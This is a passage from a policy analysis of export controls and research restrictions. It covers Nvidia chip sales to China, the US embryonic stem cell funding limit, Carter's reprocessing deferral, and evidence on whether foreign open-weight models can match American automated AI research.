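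The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The rule also treats customers unequally. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre company therefore has a new reason to want chips from elsewhere, even if nobody can yet supply as many as it needs.

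The target may also retaliate. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures shortly before the end of a truce on Chinese exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Each country can use its control over one stage of production to pressure the other, and American companies that do not make chips may bear the cost of an American chip rule.

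### Keeping the control

A government may keep a control on an item that rivals already sell. It may want to delay the buyer, the foreign item may still be worse or too scarce, or the government may consider the trade wrong, as with leg irons.

A government that wants to delay a buyer should be able to say what it needs the time for and when the delay will end. Rivals can close a gap in quality or quantity, so someone has to keep measuring it. A government that refuses to sell on principle should not claim that the control also weakens the buyer.

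When officials change their reason for a control as the facts change, they can avoid asking whether it is still worth the cost. They defend it first as a way to deny an item, then as a way to delay it, and finally as a matter of principle. The national security override limits this problem by setting an end date and requiring talks with the foreign suppliers. The 1996 encryption order did neither, and the government gave up most of that control only after years of pressure from industry.

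### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China so that it would fall below US limits on AI chips. It calculates slowly for an AI chip but moves data in and out of memory quickly. That makes it poor for training large models, which takes a great deal of calculation, but good for running trained ones. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

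Supporters of the sales pointed to Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend 910C chips introduced in 2025. On paper it could do about 300 quadrillion calculations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's leading system of 72 chips. They argued that if China already had a system like this, banning weaker American chips would do little except give Huawei the Chinese market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

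Opponents answered that Huawei could not make enough chips. They could cite Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's system makes the shortage worse because it uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, so 200,000 chips are enough for about 520 systems. It also uses about four times as much electricity.

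The published specifications show why both sides could sound right.

| Chip | Calculations per second (trillions, 16-bit) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 |

In computing power, 200,000 Huawei chips equal about 1.05 million H20s, but in memory speed they equal only 160,000. The argument for selling the H20 because China already had an alternative was therefore fairly strong for training but weak for running models at scale. It was weaker still for the H200, because that chip is better on both measures and Huawei's whole output for 2025 would have matched fewer than 160,000 of them. These figures also overstate Huawei's position, since many developers found its software harder to use than Nvidia's.

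The formal test could not have settled the matter, because it applies to national security controls and BIS controls chips of the H200's class mainly for regional stability. Even if the test had applied, its standard for China is military need. An output of 200,000 chips might well meet China's military needs but fall far short of what it needs to compete in AI, which was the concern in much of the American debate.

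The January 2026 rule allowed BIS to review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial. According to the Financial Express, Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the quantity it shipped to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they entered the country. Kessler, whose estimate had helped the opponents, now defended the sales as good for the "American technology ecosystem".

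Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia also needed permission from Beijing, which was holding the chips back. A US official called H200 exports "minimal" in July 2026, and Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, likewise reported negligible deliveries to a growing group of licensed buyers. In August, Beijing let in the first chips for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

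Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. This figure covers all its licensed Hopper data-centre products, including the H20 and H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, but $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong must therefore have been excluded from that quarter's China sales, unless the estimate of 600,000 is far too high.

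On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang, the most vocal advocate of these exports, had lost his job the week before, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes might explain the halt, but so might the stock of undelivered chips.

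Nvidia's early losses in 2025 clearly came from the American decision in April. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It also failed to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge and the lost sales partly concern the same chips, so adding them together would overstate the damage. By the quarter that ended in October 2025, the American government had promised licences, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them. From then on, much of the loss came from Chinese policy, and lifting every American control would not necessarily have recovered it.

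Estimates for the November rule on remote access differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her argument holds as long as Nvidia sells everything it can make. A control costs a company much less when other buyers are waiting than when its factories stand idle, and the satellite makers of the early 2000s had no waiting buyers.

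As of late November 2026, US policy still allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, but Nvidia was shipping neither. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November but announced no settlement on chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump raised the possibility of Blackwell sales in two or three years.

### When the control creates the supply

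China's behaviour in 2026 undermines the BIS theory that a country short of an item will try to buy it in the West. Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s while Chinese companies were short of computing power. When the November rule threatened those companies' access to rented chips, Tencent's president said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had as much computing power as nearly four years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate. The Chinese government seems to have accepted a shortage to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

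Both sides of the American dispute relied on a picture of Huawei at one moment. Its good systems did not prove that it could supply China, and its small output in 2025 did not prove that it would stay small. A factory expands when it has orders, and the control sent it orders. What a control denies the buyer in a given year is

items denied = domestic sales forbidden + rival's output without the control − rival's output with it

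Suppose American companies would sell 600,000 chips a year to China if there were no export control. A Chinese rival makes 200,000 chips in the first year. Its output would grow by 100,000 chips a year without the control and by 300,000 a year with it.

| Year | Rival's output without the control | Rival's output with the control | Chips denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
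| 2 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 1,100,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 1,400,000 | −200,000 |

An availability test would support the control in the first year, when there is too little foreign supply, and support lifting it in the fourth, when there is plenty. By then the rival would be more than twice as large as it would have been without the control. Both test results would be accurate, but the government could not learn from the first-year test that the control would cause this growth. The control might still be worthwhile, because it denies China 1.2 million chips during the first three years, when they may matter most.

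The result depends on how much faster the rival grows because of the control, which nobody can observe. If Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway, the two output columns would be almost the same and the control would keep working for much longer. China was promoting its own chip industry well before 2022, which supports that view. But Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers as long as both governments let them, and each new American restriction made it riskier to depend on those chips. Permission to buy the H200 did not remove that risk, since Washington could withdraw it again.

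## What followed when one country restricted its own research

A limit on automated AI research would restrict work at home rather than sales abroad. The best-studied restriction of this kind is the US limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, which lasted from August 2001 to March 2009.

### What the stem cell policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can renew themselves and develop into any of the body's cell types. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. To create a new line (a stock of cells that laboratories can keep growing and share), scientists had to destroy an early embryo. Congress had prohibited federal funding for such work in 1995, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited proposals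 for work on existing lines. The new Bush administration put the proposals on hold.

On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise under which federal money could pay for research on existing human embryonic stem cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) explains that the policy placed no limit on private, state or local money. It also led to the first federal grants for research on these cells. The policy was therefore more generous than what came before it, and restrictive only compared with what scientists had come to expect in 2000.

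The restriction on federal funding still mattered because the federal government paid for 63% of American academic research (Levine, 2008, *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*). Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved stem cell lines, making those lines poorly suited to treatments. Laboratories that wanted to use newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from government-funded research. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reported that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from his other work.

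### Who filled the gap

*Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007) reports that in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research, making the state's new institute one of the world's largest funders of the field. No state paid for research projects until December 2005, when New Jersey did. By 2007 the states were providing $250 million a year, whereas the NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. The state figure may be too high, since some programmes also paid for other kinds of stem cell research. *States now fund majority of human embryonic stem cell research* (2010), a Georgia Institute of Technology press release, reports that Connecticut devoted 97% of its grants to embryonic cells and California 75%, but New Jersey and New York only 21%.

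Private donors were quicker. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate very roughly that private funding matched public funding in the years after the announcement. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased total funding by prompting states, companies and charities to act. That is plausible for California, which acted in response to the federal limits, but nobody knows how much the NIH would have spent without the limits.

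The state money had a measurable effect. A study summarised by SSTI, an American group that follows state science policy, found that researchers in California and Connecticut outperformed colleagues elsewhere in the United States, while those in New York and Maryland kept pace. Although Californian researchers were now free to use other stem cell lines, *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* found that 171 of 185 studies the state had helped to fund between 2008 and 2011 used lines the Bush policy had approved. Scientists may have preferred cells whose behaviour they already knew.

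### Measuring the American share

*An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) was one of the first attempts to measure the policy's effect. It found 132 papers published by the end of 2004 whose authors had created or used human embryonic stem cells. Of the 108 papers from 2002–04 whose journals it scored for influence, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations. The gap between American and foreign output had become statistically significant. However, American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and American institutions were entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones. A gap within one field cannot show what the American share would have been without the policy.

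Levine collected 1,112 papers published up to 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 stem cell article. For comparison, he collected 1,951 that cited the first article on RNA interference (RNAi), a method of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered RNAi in 1998, but it caused little controversy. A third set contained 19,096 papers citing 50 other prominent biology articles from the same year. The United States produced 36% of the stem cell papers, 47% of the RNAi papers and 46% of the third set. Britain, Israel, Singapore and China, which had long supported stem cell research, each produced a larger share of the stem cell papers than of the third set.

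Levine could not separate the effect of the funding limits from other causes. Some research may have moved into companies, which have less reason to publish. His totals treat 1998 to 2006 as a single period, so they do not show whether the American share fell after 2001. Israel's strong result may partly reflect an early start, because an Israeli scientist was one of Thomson's co-authors.

Three later studies were more reassuring about the American position. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) used a broader database and compared the field with both RNAi and other stem cell research. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and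 Cho, 2014) divided the field by type of work.

| Study | Years | US share, embryonic stem cells | US share, comparison fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% (RNAi); 46% (other biology) |
| Löser and colleagues | 2002–06 | 41% | none |
| Löser and colleagues | 2007–11 | 42% | none |
| Moon and Cho | 1998–2001 | 22% | 47% (RNAi) |
| Moon and Cho | 2002–05 | 30% | 39% (RNAi) |
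| Moon and Cho | 2006–08 | 31% | 34% (RNAi) |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1999–2010 | 34% | 34% (RNAi); 29% (other stem cells) |

Levine and Vakili et al. found almost the same American share of stem cell research, 36% and 34% respectively, but reached opposite conclusions because the RNAi shares they used for comparison differed by 13 points. Moon and Cho's figures suggest one reason for that difference. The American share of RNAi research fell steadily as the method spread, so a study that runs to 2010 has a lower benchmark than one that stops in 2006. The two studies also counted papers differently, since Levine assigned each paper to one country and Vakili et al. credited every country involved.

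Moon and Cho's first row shows that the American share was already low in 1998–2001, when the 2001 policy had hardly had time to affect publications. This suggests that the policy did not cause the whole gap. The 22% is imprecise because few papers appeared in those years, but the earlier lack of federal money could have held American scientists back. The steady share that Löser and colleagues found can rule out a later decline but not a fall in 2001, because their first period begins in 2002.

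### When the shortfall came and who recovered

Furman and colleagues designed their study to deal with these problems. They took 16 important stem cell articles from an NIH report of June 2001, together with 51 on RNAi, and tracked the papers that cited them each year until 2007. Suppose both fields started with 100 American papers for every 100 foreign ones. If the number of American papers per 100 foreign ones is later 90 for RNAi and 54 for stem cells, American stem cell research is at 54 ÷ 90, or 60%, of its expected level. Comparing the two fields allows for the general spread of science to other countries.

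American output after the policy was an estimated 35–40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The trend was clearly upward, though this does not prove a full recovery. Little state money had arrived when the recovery began, so private money and foreign partners probably contributed more to its early stages. The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely, and other institutions only partly.

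The shortfall was already 51% in 2001. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year from start to publication, so an announcement in August could have affected few of that year's papers. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election. Levine likewise found that countries with long, unresolved debates tended to underperform, whatever rules they eventually adopted. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore have caused some of the damage.

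Löser and colleagues object to RNAi as a comparison because it needs neither rare cells nor unusual laboratory skills. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but it less clearly explains why American output fell for three years and then recovered.

The decline was clearest in the work the policy targeted, though it did not last there either. Moon and Cho found that the American share of research on creating new cell lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05, while the American share of research on turning the cells into other types and on medical uses rose. The share for new lines was 24% over the whole of 1998–2008, so it must have recovered after 2005. Only 94 of the 993 papers they studied concerned the creation of lines, so a few papers could noticeably change these shares. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if the policy had worked as written.

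### After the policy ended

President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, but there is no sign that the American position improved sharply afterwards. Löser and colleagues put the American share of papers at 41% in 2011, about the same as in 2004. *The race is on*, a study by DeRouen and colleagues, found that American publication slowed and then declined during 2008–10. Those years are too early to judge the new policy, since laboratories still had to win grants and do the work. *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found that the United States still led in 2014–16, though by less than before.

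In 2007, two years before the restriction ended, scientists learned to turn ordinary adult human cells into cells with abilities similar to those of embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. *Human Embryonic and Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Research Trends* (Kobold, Guhr and colleagues, 2015) describes expectations that these "induced" cells might make embryonic ones unnecessary. A comparison of the years before and after 2009 therefore cannot separate the effect of ending the restriction from the effect of this new alternative.

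Early gains in embryonic stem cell research also gave some countries little advantage with the new method. Sweden, Singapore, Israel and South Korea had all contributed significantly to that research, but according to Löser and colleagues none of them played a major role in work on induced cells by the end of 2011. American groups published 49% of the papers on induced cells that year.

### The example of nuclear reprocessing

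The American stem cell policy seems to have encouraged some other countries, though it was not aimed at them. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. An earlier American decision, on spent nuclear fuel, was partly meant to persuade other countries to hold back too.

Reprocessing separates plutonium and unused uranium from spent reactor fuel. Power stations can reuse the plutonium, but a country can also build bombs with it. In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. President Ford put American commercial reprocessing on hold in October 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977. Carter hoped to set an example, although he said he was not trying to impose his will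 on countries such as France, Britain and Japan.

France, Britain and Japan did not follow President Carter in restricting the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel. France expanded its plant at La Hague. Britain held a public inquiry and in 1978 approved a large new plant at Windscale, now called Sellafield. The plant opened in 1994. Japanese and German electricity companies sent spent fuel to both countries and helped pay for the new plants. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel of American origin, and in September 1977 Carter's government allowed Japan's small plant at Tokai to start work under limits. Japan later began a much larger plant at Rokkasho, which was delayed for decades.

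France and Britain took most of the international reprocessing business, but American companies would probably not have won much of it. The only commercial plant to operate in the United States, at West Valley in New York, had stopped in 1972. General Electric had given up on another in Illinois because it did not work, and a third, at Barnwell in South Carolina, never received a licence to operate. President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, yet no company went ahead. Fresh uranium had become cheap, so reprocessing made little commercial sense without government support or customers committed to paying for it.

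Historians and policy analysts disagree about whether Carter's example influenced other countries. Critics point out that the countries with the most advanced programmes ignored it. Opponents of reprocessing, such as the physicist Frank von Hippel, argue that the example helped Washington discourage countries that had not yet started, because American diplomats were not asking them to give up something the United States did itself. South Korea is often cited, but it is weak evidence because it cancelled its order for a French reprocessing plant early in 1976, under direct American pressure and before either president had acted. Countries that gave up reprocessing later did so more because of cost and local opposition. West Germany abandoned its planned plant at Wackersdorf in 1989, and Britain closed the Sellafield plant in 2018, when its orders had run out.

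### How the losses differ from those of an export control

A limit on research, unlike the satellite rule, can reduce a country's knowledge and practice as well as its sales. In stem cells, the evidence shows that American output fell temporarily across the field, most clearly in the creation of new lines. It does not show that Americans lost access to knowledge produced abroad, since they could read foreign papers and work with the people who wrote them. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author, according to Vakili and colleagues. In 2002–10 American scientists in the field worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. In other stem cell research and RNAi, the ratio was 1.5.

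Researchers can also leave, taking their training with them. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell scientist, moved from the University of California to Cambridge in 2001. None of these studies counted how many others did the same, so a general loss of trained people has not been shown. Owen-Smith and McCormick warned of such a loss, but they also found that 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first paper in the field in 2004 were American. This suggests that scientists were not avoiding the field, though the figures do not track individual careers.

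Commercial losses are also unproven. *Minding the Stem Cell Gap*, from the Center for American Progress, argued for changing the policy and claimed that it hurt American competitiveness. But the studies counted papers, and Vakili and colleagues leave the effects on patents, licensing and drug development to further research.

A scientist refused money by the NIH could get a grant from California, because the policy restricted one source of money and left the research itself legal. California could not have given a licence to an exporter refused one by the State Department. Other countries restricted the research itself. Vakili and colleagues classified ten countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, as having constrained policies. These countries produced 28% of other stem cell papers and 25% of RNAi papers, but only 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells. Levine found that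 Japan and France were also slow to take up RNAi, but a general weakness in new methods would have lowered the ten countries' RNAi share as well. Public opposition may have discouraged some scientists in these countries regardless of the law, and Vakili and colleagues had to use judgement in classifying countries that later relaxed their rules. Even so, the gap between these countries' share of human embryonic stem cell papers and their share of the other papers is much larger than any lasting gap found for the United States.

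## Whether automated AI research is already available abroad

The four criteria of the foreign availability test cover goods that cross a border, so nobody could file a claim about research that an American laboratory does for itself. The criteria are still useful for sorting the evidence on whether developers elsewhere can already do the automated AI research that a US limit would stop. The answer depends heavily on how an assessor defines the item.

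### Defining the item

Automated AI research requires a model that can do research tasks, software tools that let the model act, and enough computing power to run many copies of the model and the experiments they design. The tools, often called a scaffold, let the model run programs, search the web, keep notes and hand work to other copies of itself. Unlike a plasma etching machine, which is a single product, automated AI research has parts that can be available separately, so a rival may have the model and the tools but lack the chips.

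Availability also depends on the kind of research. In research engineering, someone else has already chosen the question, and the work consists of writing code, running training jobs and improving a known score. An open-ended project also involves choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle them and noticing when an approach has failed. A limit that covered only complete open-ended projects might restrict something no country has yet, and then there would be no American product for a foreign one to match.

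### What American laboratories have automated

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own reports. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's definition, under which people direct the system and it handles "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

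OpenAI also reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Some of that work may be experiments that nobody would have run by hand.

Figures about code have a similar weakness, because a company could have AI write nearly all its code and still be far from automating its research. Suppose that writing code takes up 60% of a project's time and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 40% + 6% = 46% as long as before, so it is only about 2.2 times faster, or less if people have to spend longer checking the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the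 bottleneck at Anthropic.

Nobody outside the laboratories regularly publishes a measure of research automation, but one careful independent check has been done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The agents could not look up the answers because they were not yet on the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

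The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. As instructed, they sought reviews from other AI systems, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, although the research design needed changing.

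Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own tools, and most of the same failures appeared, so the result does not seem to depend on one model or scaffold. They planned further tests with newer models, which may do better.

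The study and OpenAI's announcement are compatible, because an intern that does well-defined tasks under direction could still fail at the things these agents failed at. American laboratories have demonstrated automated research engineering under human direction. That is the most sensible capability to look for abroad, since the evidence for anything beyond it is still weak even in the United States.

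### Availability in fact and the foreign source

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so its availability in fact is easy to establish. The strongest open-weight models in 2026 have come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Developers in any country can run them on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded.

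There is good evidence that these models can do demanding technical work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that did not yet have the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Developing such attacks requires understanding unfamiliar code and testing until something works, which is also much of research engineering. But the two tasks are different, and a direct test of Chinese models on AI research would be much better evidence.

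Laboratories abroad do not lack the tools to automate AI research. Kirgis and colleagues used a scaffold called OpenClaw because it works with models from different developers, so a foreign laboratory could use it with an open-weight model instead of an American one.

In the etching case, BIS staff visited a foundry to see a Chinese machine at work. The nearest equivalent here would be records of how much of the work AI did on Z.ai's or Moonshot's latest model. A company that makes a good coding model has strong reasons to use it in its own research, so some use is very likely. But without such records, an assessor could not tell whether a Chinese laboratory's models write an occasional script or run most of its experiments.

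Z.ai and Moonshot also count as non-US sources under Part 768, because they are outside US jurisdiction. Their independence from American technology is less certain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Kimi K3 owes some of its ability to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese developers rely on this method, part of the apparent foreign supply is a delayed copy of American work, much as some "ITAR-free" satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts. Many Chinese companies also buy or rent American chips. None of this affects models that people have already downloaded, but it could affect how good the next ones are.

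An assessor could therefore find with high confidence that a model and tools for research engineering are available from a non-US source. This finding would probably change only if evidence showed that the open-weight models fail at research engineering despite succeeding at other coding work. There is no evidence that a foreign developer has a working system for complete open-ended projects.

### How far behind the open models are

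Comparable quality is harder to judge. The best-known estimate is from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, it found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

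To convert points into months, Epoch identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better than that one, and counted the time since that date as the day's lag. Because benchmark results are noisy, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the data. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

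That standard is generous, because an open-weight model can meet it while probably still being worse than the model it is compared with. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, had scored 153.5, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap considerably. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

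Epoch gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Adjusting Epoch's estimate to match would give a lag of nearly eight months. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and some of these companies may run the models badly.

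The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied only cyber attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

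The larger gap on long attacks may matter more for research, which also requires a model to follow a plan for days. But AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and could not tell whether a model got stuck for lack of cyber skill or lack of persistence. The evaluators made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They also warned that GLM-5.2's results did not show that later open-weight models would match the large jumps two American models made in April 2026.

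That warning was reasonable. According to The Decoder, British and American government evaluators later found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, although it beat GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

| Source | What it tested | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
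| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter standard) |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long cyber attacks | July 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber benchmarks combined | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they don't directly measure how far China is behind the United States. Some open-weight models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. In the spring of 2026 the distinction made little practical difference, because Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, scored higher than any closed Chinese model in Epoch AI's table. But developers also use their unreleased models for research. The gap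 that matters for research is therefore larger than the published one if American laboratories keep their best models private for longer than Chinese ones do, and smaller if the reverse is true.

The figures also don't measure research ability. Most benchmarks use tasks with checkable answers, and agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could do such tasks but failed at work without them. Two models with the same overall score might differ greatly in how well they choose experiments. American and Chinese models may also both be unable to do open-ended research at present, which would make them equal at it.

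On this evidence, the best foreign models are comparable to American models from roughly four to eight months earlier, but not to the current best. Confidence in that finding is moderate for coding and low for research. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the Kirgis and colleagues study with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 alongside the newest American models, on the same questions, with graders who did not know which model wrote each paper. A larger sample of papers would also help, since a difference between two models on two papers could easily be due to chance.

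The consequences depend on how widely the limit applies. If it covered only the most capable systems, there would be no comparable foreign product yet. A limit on all use of AI in AI research would also cover work that an eight-month-old American model can do, which foreign developers could easily match. The control on etching machines for features of 65 nanometres "or less" was too broad in the same way.

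### A control that moved with the open models

The US government tried to solve this problem for AI models with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, a measure BIS chose as a rough proxy for capability. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they met security conditions. BIS would normally refuse licences to most others.

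BIS explained the threshold with a foreign availability argument. It said that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations were already stored around the world and "available from foreign sources", so controlling them would be ineffective. It also expected foreign models to keep improving, which would make any fixed threshold out of date.

The rule exempted published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time and judged that, for the moment, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without losing the exemption, as long as the extra training stayed below a quarter of the original training or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

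The second provision exempted a closed model from licensing if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than would be needed to match the capability of the most advanced published open-weight model. Officials would judge capability by combining widely used benchmarks. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, this provision let the threshold "float upwards" as better open-weight models appeared. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it.

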